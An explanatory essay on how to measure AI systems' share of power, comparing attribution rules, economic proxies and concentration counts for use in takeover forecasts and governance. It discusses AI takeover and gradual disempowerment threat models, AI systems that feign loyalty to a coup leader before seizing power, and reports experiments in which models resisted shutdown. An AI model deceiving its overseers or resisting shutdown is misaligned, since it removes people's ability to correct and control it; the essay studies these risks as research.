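# Measuring the share of power held by AI: choosing a measure, setting a threshold, and using it in takeover forecasts and governance

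## What "share of power" means in AI disempowerment scenarios

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) takeover, and proposals to prevent it, often depend on how much power AI systems hold. In an AI takeover, AI systems end up with power that people have lost. A forecaster may ask in what year AI will hold half of all power, and a legislator may want a rule that applies once it holds a tenth, but there is no agreed way to measure either share.

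A power share is one holder's part of a stated total. The claim "AI holds half of all power" is therefore neither true nor false until it specifies a holder (the actor credited with the power), a quantity to measure and a total to divide by. Suppose a country's AI systems do work worth 50 per cent of national output, own nothing, and take 5 per cent of the government's decisions without a human signing off. An economist who credits AI systems with the work they do would put their share at 50 per cent. A lawyer who asks who owns the proceeds would put it at zero, and a civil servant who counts final decisions would put it at 5 per cent. All three figures are correct for what they measure. The choice of total also changes the result. If the country produces a tenth of world output and no other country uses AI, the economist's figure falls to 5 per cent when measured against world output.

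### Resources and influence

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can get his way despite resistance, "regardless of the basis on which this probability rests". He recognised that this definition was broad, since almost any quality or circumstance might let someone impose their will, so he also defined a narrower concept, the probability that a given group will obey a given command. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power in the broad sense, but it has the narrower kind only if it can give them orders and expect them to comply. An AI system could likewise have a good deal of power without anyone having put it in command, which is a reason to keep the broad definition of power as an actor's ability to bring about outcomes it favours, including against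 resistance.

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, turned this into something one could in principle calculate. He wrote in 1957 about relations among people, so applying his scheme to AI systems is an extension of it. For Dahl, the amount of power an actor has over someone is a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(response, if the actor acts) − P(response, if the actor does not act)

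Suppose the chance that the Senate raises taxes is 0.4 if the President appeals for it on television and 0.1 if he doesn't. The President's power over the Senate on that matter, by that means, is the difference, M = 0.3. If the chance is the same either way, M is zero and he has no such power.

Dahl distinguished this from the base of power, the resources an actor can draw on, such as patronage, a veto, charm or money. A base is inert until someone exploits it, and studying it tells us about power only as far as we can infer what responses the resources would produce. In *The Concept of Power in the Study of International Relations*, Holsti similarly criticized writers who use "power" for a country's military forces, because they are discussing its capability rather than the influence it wields.

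A share of resources need not equal a share of influence. An owner may leave resources idle or let someone else decide how to use them. A small holding can decide an outcome if it tips the balance, while a shareholder with 49 per cent of the votes can lose every simple majority vote to one with 51 per cent.

Influence also varies with the subject. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their apparent influence on Senate votes from 1946 to 1954, once for foreign policy and once for tax and economic policy. Only three senators were in the top group on both. Senator McCarran came last on foreign policy but was in the top group on tax and economic policy, so there is no useful answer to how much power he had overall. Dahl thought there was no valid general way to add up influence over different people and different matters. For example, Dahl could bring ten students to an examination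 on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought no one could say which of them had more power without first deciding to treat the two relationships as comparable.

The Senate study used only recorded votes, so a senator who always guessed how the majority would vote, and voted that way, would rank at the top without influencing anybody. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. An AI adviser could be a chameleon too. A minister might accept its every recommendation only because it has learned to recommend what the minister was going to do anyway.

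Dahl thought researchers would have to use defective measures of power, but that the formal definition would at least let them know how each one was defective. This seems the right approach to measures of AI power too.

### Three ways people could lose power

What a measure has to detect depends on the scenario. Three types recur in the literature, and they leave power in different hands.

In a sudden AI takeover, AI systems seize power against human opposition, possibly after deceiving the people who run them. Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) sets out the usual reasoning: some future systems will pursue goals, power helps with almost any goal, and systems that are numerous, highly capable and already embedded in armies and economies might get it.

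In gradual disempowerment, firms, governments and individuals hand one function after another to AI systems because the systems do the job better or more cheaply. This continues until people can no longer control the result, and it doesn't require anyone to seize power.

The remaining possibility is power concentration, in which a small group of people uses AI to rule everyone else. The AI systems involved may hold no power of their own, so a measure that counts only power held by AI could stay at zero throughout.

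Disempowerment, a large and lasting loss of human control, can be sudden or gradual. It amounts to AI takeover if AI systems end up holding what people lose, so a slow slide can finish in takeover too. (Bales uses "takeover" more narrowly, for cases where AI systems actively seize power.)

Bales distinguishes power over others from power to do things, and argues that AI systems can gain the second kind without people losing power. Illegitimate power over others comes at someone's expense, because if one party dominates, another is dominated. Power to do things can increase for several parties at once. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and the options that come with it, and the patients gain options too. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power is about power to do things, so it needs further steps to show that humans would be disempowered.

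Shares always sum to one, so they don't show whether the total has grown. Suppose people command 95 units of some resource out of 100, and after an AI-driven boom they command 500 out of 1,000. Their share has fallen from 95 per cent to 50, but the amount they command has more than quintupled. Whether they have been disempowered depends on how the other 500 units can be used against them.

Bales distinguishes three things that might happen to people in such a world. AI systems might exercise illegitimate power over them (domination), deprive them of the capacity to build a decent life (incapacitation), or take over the decisions that shape civilisation (disenfranchisement). These do not always occur together. In one of his cases, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way. Humanity then has a tiny share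 of all resources and no say in the broadest course of events. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call that disempowerment, but anyone writing a definition has to decide.

He also lists conditions that must hold for the radical outcomes to be likely, including that some AI systems have goals of very wide scope and that force serves those goals better than trade with people. He finds the existing arguments for these claims speculative. So a rising AI share of power is at most evidence that people are losing control, and its strength as evidence depends on assumptions that we can't check by measuring AI power.

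### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. They attribute this partly to deliberate action, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly to the fact that these institutions have needed people. They suspect the second reason may matter more.

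States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave rulers a reason to educate the population and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security services with humans, who can refuse an order. In the US economy, labour has received around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent, so people do most of the production and direct most of the demand.

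If AI systems can do the work, fund the treasury and staff the police, governments no longer need people for these things and lose the reason to keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil revenue and similar income, depend less on taxing their citizens, and tend to be more autonomous from them. The comparison is suggestive but limited, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and nobody has seen a state that needs neither.

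Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to correct the economy, for example by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, would move the burden onto the state. People would depend on the government for their living just as the government stopped depending on them for revenue. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, and people could grow richer in absolute terms for a long time while their relative influence fell. By October 2026 the argument had reached general news coverage, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*.

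Tom Davidson's *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* raises the objection that matters most for measurement. Davidson grants that wages may vanish, but argues that someone would still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn something, governments can tax it. The heads of leading states and AI companies would also keep their offices, and aligned AI (AI that does what its principals intend) would truthfully warn them if they were losing control. On this view, most people may well lose power, but to other people rather than to AI. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

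The reply is that people can keep title to a thing while losing control of it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. In a starker case, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the King's name, but the King has practically no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. An AI-run ministry might likewise act in the name of a head who has little say in what it does.

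English kings hardly lost power unnoticed. Charles I was executed after a civil war and James II lost his throne in a revolution, so the royal example looks at least as much like a violent takeover as a gradual one. The aristocrats are a better case for the reply, but they lost power to other people, which is what Davidson expects to happen again. His objection seems stronger than the reply where AI really is aligned to particular owners, and weaker where AI serves an institution whose nominal heads have stopped directing it.

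For anyone choosing a measure, the dispute depends on Dahl's distinction, in which ownership and office belong to the base of power. An analyst who measures AI's share by what AI systems legally own will find that people keep all the power, and will have decided the dispute in Davidson's favour by choosing that measure.

### Human control and five ways to approximate it

All these scenarios threaten human control, meaning people's ability to change outcomes if enough of them want to and act through the means they have, including votes, courts, strikes, purchases and, in the last resort, revolt. This definition uses Dahl's difference in probabilities, with people as the actor. Suppose a large majority wants to end an AI-run benefits system, and the chance that it ends within five years is 0.7 if they campaign and vote against it and 0.1 if they do nothing, a difference of 0.6. Ten years later,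 the chances are 0.12 and 0.10. People have lost almost all control over that matter, though AI systems might produce the same share of national output at both dates.

People who delegate a decision to an AI system still have control over it in this sense, as long as they could take it back. Davidson argues that aligned AI could even increase people's effective control, because it would be better at getting them what they want.

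The difficulty is that human control concerns what would happen if people pushed, and mostly they aren't pushing. Analysts therefore need a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one they cannot measure directly. There are five main candidates, some of them close to indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose:

- Economic output is the value of what AI systems produce, or the income that flows from it.
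- Compute is the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI systems.
- Decision rights are the formal or actual authority to make a decision, veto it or set its agenda.
- Coercive capacity is the ability to compel or destroy by force, including control of weapons, police and soldiers.
- A chokepoint is an input or system that many others depend on and cannot soon replace.

All five are resources in Dahl's sense, even decision rights, since he counted the President's veto as part of the base of power. Each can therefore rise or fall without any change in human control.

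Measuring AI's share of power starts with deciding who counts as holding it, because the same output or weapon counts towards AI or towards people depending on who gets the credit for it. The next steps are to choose a measure and test whether it changes when people actually lose control. It makes sense to set a threshold only after that, because a figure such as 50 per cent is unclear until the measure is chosen. The threshold is the level at which a forecast event counts as having happened or a rule begins to apply, and once set it can be used in a forecast question or a policy.

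## Deciding whose power is counted

To calculate AI's share of power, an analyst needs an attribution rule, which specifies whether power exercised through an AI system belongs to the AI or to people. For example, when an AI system that does the purchasing for a supermarket chain drops a supplier, and the supplier goes bankrupt, the power to do that might belong to the AI system that made the choice, the managers who let it choose, or the shareholders who own both the chain and the software.

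Holders of power don't have to be human. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) gives the corporation as the standard example of a non-human legal agent. A corporation owns property, signs contracts and sues in its own name, and states have a similar status. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that AI systems, by contrast, are property under current law, with no rights, duties or liability of their own. But legal status is a poor guide to who runs things. Roman slaves managed businesses with funds their masters let them use, even though the law treated them as property and held their masters liable for their deals.

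### Three attribution rules

An analyst can credit power to whoever legally owns the AI system and the assets it manages, to whoever makes the choices in practice, or to whoever could override those choices. Consider a freight company whose shareholders are all people. An AI system makes 90 per cent of its decisions, human staff make the rest, and a human board may dismiss the AI system whenever it likes. (These figures, and those in the other worked examples below, are invented illustrations.)

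Measured by ownership, AI's share of power in the company is 0 per cent, which is easy to check in a share register. But as long as AI systems are property, the share will be 0 per cent for every company, so it is no use as a warning.

Counted by practice, the AI share is 90 per cent. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) supports this way of counting, arguing that AI systems are actors because their design embeds decision-making power, and that accepting this doesn't require granting them legal personhood or moral agency. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the example of an AI agent asked to organise a poetry reading. It must pick a venue, decide whom to invite and deal with clashing schedules, and no human makes those choices or even thinks about them. But making choices for people need not reduce their power. Bales discusses a basketball coach who sets the team's training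 and positions with the players' consent and for their benefit, and it would be odd to say that this coach disempowers the team.

Measured by override, the AI share depends on whether the board could run the company without the AI system. If the company has experienced managers, records they can read and enough cash to survive a difficult few months, the board could take back every decision, and the AI share is 0 per cent. If the company would collapse within a week without the system, the right to dismiss it gives the board very little power, and the AI share is 90 per cent. In an intermediate case, people could take over purchasing and hiring, which account for 60 per cent of all decisions, but not the minute-by-minute routing and pricing, which account for 30 per cent, so the AI share is 30 per cent.

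The case is more complicated if the board could replace the AI system only with another supplier's. The current system holds little power because it is easy to replace, but the board still can't do without AI. The AI share by override is therefore 0 per cent if this system is counted alone, and 90 per cent if AI systems are counted together. The combined figure seems more relevant to a forecast of AI takeover, although being able to switch suppliers gives the board some say in what its AI system does.

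Override is the rule closest to human control, since it concerns what would happen if people tried to override a decision. It also fits the view, which Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, that power over others is an ability someone can have without using it, so a board that never intervenes may still be in charge.

Arbel and colleagues describe software engineers in roughly this position. The engineers could review every step an AI agent takes, or shut it down, but most let it finish and intervene only if they dislike the result. Arbel and colleagues call this nominal control. The term seems too harsh where the engineers could still do the work themselves, and about right where they no longer understand the code. The main drawback of the override rule is that an observer would see the same behaviour in both cases. The AI share by practice is much easier to track, so it makes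 sense to track that share and to investigate override wherever it is high.

### Using AI without losing power

The share by practice is close to a measure of AI adoption. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, makes the main objection to relying on adoption figures, which is that many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment do not distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may simply be getting more done. This objection seems right, and it applies to the freight company too, since the figure could be 90 per cent whether the owners have more control over their business than ever or have lost it.

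Other evidence could separate the two. The post suggests interviewing people who use AI in a particular job about whether they feel disempowered, checking whether they can predict what the system will do, and planting bad decisions to see whether they approve them. It also questions whether having more options always means having more power. If an AI hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons, that person isn't particularly empowered. A board that has the authority to dismiss its AI system but no idea what would happen next is in a similar position.

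Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment directly in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude in *Who's in Charge?*. They rated each conversation for its potential to leave someone with distorted beliefs about reality, value judgments that weren't their own, or actions at odds with their values. The most common severe rating was for distorted beliefs, and fewer than one in a thousand conversations received it. In one pattern, users had Claude script their romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Some people who sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

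On this evidence, most use of AI looks harmless, at least to the individual user. But conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up from users more often than average. This is a problem for self-reports, because people may like an interaction that disempowers them, at least at the time.

Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, but a measure of power also needs to count some other losses. Their rule is reasonable for one person on one journey, because someone who has GPS is no worse off for being unable to navigate by the stars. But if nobody at a shipping line can navigate without GPS, whoever runs GPS has power over the shipping line. For a firm or a ministry, the best evidence of this dependence might be what happens when its AI system goes down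 for a week.

### Power held by a few people

An AI share compares people as a whole with AI systems as a whole, so it doesn't show how people divide power among themselves. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), offer a definition of the extreme case with three parts:

- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, for example because they have better models or more chips than anyone else.
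- They use it to severely disempower a majority of people, whether through politics, economic pressure, force or control over what people know.
- The result becomes entrenched, so that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". This might happen because a ruler no longer needs generals and officials who could turn against him, or because nobody needs the population's labour.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how a leader could stop needing the support of soldiers, civil servants and workers by replacing them with AI systems loyal only to him. Strikes and civil disobedience might then stop working.

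The AI share would stay at zero if measured by ownership or by override, because the leader's government owns the AI systems and he can override them. The share measured by practice would be high, but it would be just as high in a democracy that automated its civil service for everyone's benefit.

A second count can fill the gap, such as the smallest number of people who together hold more than half of the power that remains with people. In the three example countries below, the attribution rule is override.

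| Country | AI share of power | Fewest people holding over half of the human part |
|---|---|---|
| Power spread widely among people | 0% | 2 million |
| One ruling circle with a loyal AI army and civil service | 0% | 12 |
| AI systems that nobody can override | 80% | 2 million |

The first country has the same AI share as the second and the same count of people as the third, so neither measure alone would distinguish all three.

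For the world as a whole, an analyst could start from present-day figures. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. A company with 10 per cent would have more than ten times the share of any company today.

This second count covers only the first part of Stead and Hobbs's definition. A founder might hold a large share of a country's wealth while voters could still tax that wealth and courts could still break up the founder's company. To show that a majority had permanently lost power, an analyst would need evidence about what voters and courts could still do.

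The count can also miss concentration if it uses the wrong quantity. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar described a future in which politicians win elections by offering people material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Votes would be spread as evenly as they are now and most people would be getting richer, so only a count of who makes the decisions would show the concentration.

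Power in human hands is also not necessarily the better outcome. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that people willing to seize power are more likely than others to have traits such as callousness, and may be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely for an AI. But an AI takeover would suggest that attempts to give AI systems good values had failed. The comparison is speculative, but it is a reason to report how concentrated power is among people alongside the AI share.

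The two dangers can also turn into each other. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers a coup leader whose AI systems only pretend to be loyal and later take power for themselves. Until they do, an analyst would probably count all their power as his.

### AI systems that own property

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. An analyst measuring the AI share by ownership could credit the A-corp's assets to the AI systems that run it, or trace ownership through to the human shareholders and get zero. Analysts who trace the ownership of ordinary companies back to people should do the same here. But if a legislature let AI systems own property outright, the AI share by ownership would jump on the day the law took effect, even if decisions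 were made exactly as before.

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would accumulate resources and speed up gradual disempowerment. They reply that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that people would keep the vote and could ban AI from critical sectors. This reply depends on voters still controlling the government, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that control.

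Some AI systems might have no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that nothing technical prevents an AI system from trading shares through bank accounts it controls. It also describes an AI system that people get used to trusting with a certain kind of dispute and that keeps running after its owner is gone. Counting power by ownership gives no answer in these cases, and counting it by practice assigns it to the AI system. If power is counted by override, the answer depends on whether a bank could freeze the accounts, or whether the people in dispute could realistically go elsewhere.

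### One holder or a thousand

Counting a thousand copies of a model as one holder or as a thousand does not change the total AI share, but it matters a great deal for any question about a single holder. If each copy holds 0.05 per cent of all power, the AI share is 50 per cent either way. The largest AI holder has 50 per cent if the copies are counted together and 0.05 per cent if they are counted separately.

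Arbel and colleagues want courts to be able to hold AI agents liable, and they would count those agents by their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either behaves badly. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If each is satisfied when either gets what she wants, they are in effect one agent, and the law has to punish both.

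This approach works for power too, because agents with the same goals can pool their power. Copies would count as one holder if they pursue a shared goal, but as many if each aims only to complete its own user's task. Systems from different companies could also count as one holder if their goals matched.

The copies' goals are hard to determine, since two copies can behave alike while pursuing different ones. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when told that no other copy of them existed. They think this suggests that at least some models care about their copies. This evidence is weak because the wording of the instructions also affected the results. For now it would be better to report the largest AI holder's share twice, once assuming that copies act together and once assuming that they don't.

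Treating all AI systems as one holder of power would need even stronger evidence. *The Digital Gorilla* does not count markets as actors because no unified system coordinates the people in them, and the same may be true of AI systems that compete on behalf of rival firms. Their combined share is worth knowing even though it is not the power of one actor.

### Successors that people choose

People might also hand over power on purpose. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and quicker to act than people. The blogger wants several conditions met first, including strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and a willingness to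 revise their values.

Bentham's Bulldog compares this to representative democracy, in which voters hand power to the people they elect. The comparison holds only while voters can take the power back. One route Bentham's Bulldog favours is giving AI systems political rights, after which they would make nearly all decisions because they would outnumber people. In a country with 300 million human voters and 3 billion AI voters, people would have about 9 per cent of the votes and could not reverse the change at an election.

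If people could not reverse the handover by any other means either, it would be an AI takeover, even if a welcome one. Bales's narrower sense of the term would exclude it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* would also exclude it, because it counts an AI system as trying to take over only if the system chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help bring about a takeover. An AI system that only accepted power when people offered it would not meet that test. The test is sensible for judging an AI system's motives, but a power share measures who ends up with the power. A forecaster who wants to exclude voluntary handovers can define the event to exclude them, but should still record the AI share as high.

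Such an exclusion needs a test of whether people chose knowingly, which may be hard to write. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* examines why the belief that AI should succeed humanity might spread whether or not it is true. If AI systems had done much of the persuading, a large majority in favour would be weak evidence of an informed choice. The conditions Bentham's Bulldog sets cover the AI systems and how far people have tested them, but not how many people would have to agree. Even a unanimous vote would bind people born later, who could not undo it if they disagreed.

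## Measuring power by economic output and income

Economic measures are an obvious place to start, because statisticians have tracked output and income for generations and money can buy many other kinds of power. But they can give very different results for the same economy. Suppose people do 100 tasks at $50 each and AI systems do 900 at $0.50 each. AI then does 90 per cent of the tasks but receives only $450 of the $5,450 spent, or about 8 per cent. (These figures, and those in the other worked examples below, are invented illustrations.)

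An analyst has four main economic measures to choose from:

| Measure | Calculation | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of GDP | Value added by AI systems ÷ GDP | Sales of AI services, spending on training models, and the cost of the electricity and labour behind them |
| Labour share | Workers' pay and benefits ÷ output | National accounts and payroll records |
| Task share | Tasks done by AI ÷ all tasks | A list of tasks and a record of who or what does each one |
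| Unsupervised AI spending | Spending that AI decides without human approval ÷ all spending | Payment records that include who approved each purchase |

Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. Only the labour share has a long series of official statistics.

### AI's share of GDP

In standard national accounts, an AI system is either capital, like a lathe, or an input that a business uses up, like electricity. Spending on AI is spread across cloud computing, software, professional services and other industries, so the published tables don't show its contribution separately. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US GDP, note that the bureau's tables have separate categories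 for three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but none for AI alone. They expect that new government surveys to measure AI's contribution would take many years, and that until then statisticians would need company accounts and data bought from private firms.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, made an estimate anyway. They imagined that all US data centres and AI laboratories sat on an island that sells AI services to the mainland, invests in new models, and imports electricity and human labour. AI GDP is what the island produces minus what it imports. To estimate it, they worked out from electricity use how many hours the chips were running and multiplied those hours by rental prices. They had little data on how companies divide their chips between training models and serving users, so they assumed an equal split. For 2025 the sum is:

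$109.6bn training + $164.4bn services − $11.9bn electricity − $11.3bn labour ≈ $251bn

That is less than 1 per cent of a US economy of about $30 trillion, and similar to the revenues of US passenger airlines.

Training makes up two fifths of the island's output, but a model does no work for customers while it is being trained. An investment boom could therefore raise AI's share of GDP before AI systems had taken over any more work. The money also goes to the companies that own the models and data centres, so it counts as AI's share only if an analyst credits power to whoever exercises it in practice.

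### Why falling prices matter

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark, or standard test, has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest just after AI first reaches a given score, and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market, but the decline is so steep that the exact rate hardly matters here.

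The economy with 1,000 tasks can illustrate the effect on AI's measured share. A year later, the price of an AI task has fallen 13-fold, AI systems do five times as many tasks as before, and people have lost 40 of their 100 tasks.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by people | 100 at $50 | 60 at $50 |
| Tasks done by AI | 900 at $0.50 | 4,500 at just under $0.04 |
| AI share of tasks | 90% | 99% |
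| AI share of spending | 8% | 5% |

AI's share of spending fell in a year when people lost two fifths of their work.

This has not happened in the real economy so far. Falling prices have slowed the rise in AI's share but not reversed it, because use has grown faster than prices have fallen. By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, the quality-adjusted output of AI services rose about 39-fold in 2025 while its price fell about 16-fold, so spending rose about 2.4-fold. The growth in spending continued into 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

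The reversal could come once there is little left to automate. Once a company has AI process all its invoices, each further price cut reduces what it spends on AI. By then it may have no staff who know how to process an invoice. Computer chips are a partial precedent. As Korinek and McKelvey point out, each generation of chips was so much cheaper for the same performance that the industry's share of GDP stayed modest for decades, even though its output grew enormously.

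Analysts can correct for falling prices by valuing AI's output at an earlier year's prices. In 2023 prices, Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP for 2025 comes to $31 trillion, about the size of the whole US economy. The same output therefore equals less than 1 per cent of US GDP or roughly all of it, depending on which year's prices they use.

The larger figure is not a believable measure of power, since nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) adds that extra speed and capability may be worth less and less to users beyond some point. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that even if all the improvement in AI had passed straight into final goods and services, it would have added only about 4 percentage points to real US GDP growth in 2025. The figure at current prices probably understates how much people rely on AI, and the figure at 2023 prices greatly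 overstates it. It isn't clear where between them the right figure lies.

### Labour's share of income

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the US labour share at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The bureau's figure for the third quarter was 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A year earlier it was 53.8 per cent (Fortune, 2026).

These figures cover businesses outside farming, which produce about 76 per cent of GDP, so they are not comparable with the figure of around 60 per cent of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues use. They also depend on the bureau's assumption that self-employed people, whose income is partly pay and partly profit, earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector.

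The other 47 per cent goes mostly to people and institutions that own assets, as profits, rents and interest, so it is not AI's share. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) calls the labour share a barometer of the contest between labour and capital. The labour share is therefore closer to a measure of how power is divided among people than of how much AI holds.

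AI probably doesn't explain much of the recent fall. The labour share has been falling for decades, which GDN Online attributes partly to weaker unions and globalisation. Hours worked outside farming rose by 0.2 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so people weren't doing less paid work. Instead, a larger part of businesses' revenue went to non-labour payments, which include profits. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, these payments rose by 8.8 per cent per unit of output across the business sector, while labour costs per unit rose by 1.4 per cent. AI may still have contributed if workers accepted lower pay because they feared replacement, but the labour share alone can't separate that from other causes.

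### AI adoption and the share of tasks

Official statistics count the businesses that use AI, which is very different from counting the tasks it does. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 per cent of US businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. TechInformed reports just over 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2026.

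Measured AI adoption is much higher when the measure is based on workers rather than businesses. The Census Bureau's rate rises to 32 per cent when weighted by employment, because large firms are more likely to use AI, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 per cent of firms used AI at the end of 2025, while about 41 per cent of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work.

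Changes in survey wording also complicate comparisons over time. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A forecaster who joined the two series would mistake some of the effect of the new wording for growth in AI use.

None of these figures measures the share of tasks done by AI. A firm where one person occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has automated its accounts. According to EIG (2026), a US think tank, surveys struggle to do better because people understand "AI" differently, some use it inside other software without knowing, and the share of tasks users do with it varies widely. Researchers at Brookings, another think tank, propose an index that would combine surveys with usage data from AI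 providers. This data would help because providers can see how much work their systems are doing even when the user doesn't know.

AI's share of tasks also depends on how work is divided into tasks. Suppose each of the 900 tasks that AI does in the opening example would take a person a minute, and each of the 100 that people do takes an hour. AI then does 90 per cent of the tasks but only 13 per cent of the work measured in human time (15 of 115 hours). Weighting tasks by human time seems better, because splitting a job into smaller steps then doesn't raise the share. But it still gives a minute spent formatting a table the same weight as a minute spent deciding whom to hire.

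### Spending that no human approves

Unsupervised AI spending measures how much AI systems decide what to buy, and so what other people and machines produce, whereas the measures so far concern who does the work. Two economies could have the same AI share of GDP even if people choose nearly everything AI makes in one and AI systems place most of the orders in the other. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the second kind, where AI systems choose suppliers, investments and staff, and production might eventually serve purposes that have nothing to do with people.

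National accounts record how much buyers spent and on what, but not who approved the purchase. To find that out, an analyst would need records from companies' purchasing systems, banks and AI providers, and a definition of approval. Suppose AI agents choose $60 million of a company's $100 million in purchases. Staff must approve any order over $10,000, and the agents' smaller orders total $20 million. Under the company's rules, unsupervised spending is 20 per cent of the total. If staff approve every large order within seconds without reading it, the actual share is closer to 60 per cent.

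The total also needs a definition, and it would be better to count only purchases of goods, services and new equipment. Trading programs buy and sell the same stocks repeatedly, so including financial trades would produce a very high AI share that had little to do with AI agents running businesses.

### How income brings influence

People's income shapes the economy even when they aren't trying to influence anything. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, farmers grow coffee and hauliers transport it because people have money to spend on coffee, and people have that money mainly because they work.

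Workers could lose bargaining power before AI replaces any of them. If an employer can use an AI system to do a task for $0.50 that now costs $50, a worker's threat to strike is weak. Wages might then fall before spending on AI rises much, so labour's share of income could be an earlier warning sign than AI's share of GDP.

Consumers could lose influence in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing could then become unaffordable, even if entertainment were practically free. This assumes that AI systems are buying for purposes of their own, or for institutions that no longer serve people. If they are buying on behalf of households, the households still direct the spending.

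Governments listen to whoever funds them. Taxes on income and payrolls are the main source of revenue in rich countries, and Korinek and McKelvey warn that a finance ministry relying on conventional data would underestimate the chance of a sharp fall in taxable wages. Suppose taxes on wages provide 70 per cent of a government's revenue today and 15 per cent in twenty years, with five AI companies providing most of the rest. Ministers would have more to fear from one of those companies moving abroad than from a general strike.

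Money also pays for lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes. An AI industry with most of a country's income could do the same on a larger scale, while people who had lost their wages would find it harder to fund a campaign against it.

### Influence without income, and income without influence

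Most of this does not require income from work. People can buy coffee or fund a campaign with dividends, pensions or payments from the state. If people own the AI companies, as Davidson expects, most people's influence would depend on how widely that ownership is shared. The labour share could be 10 per cent whether every citizen held an equal stake in a national fund or a few hundred families owned everything.

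Votes don't depend on income either. Retired people do little paid work, and politicians still compete for their support. But retired people are weak evidence about a state that doesn't need anyone to work, because the state that pays their pensions still needs other people to work. Norway has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues, so it is more encouraging than most of the oil states that worry Kulveit and colleagues, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

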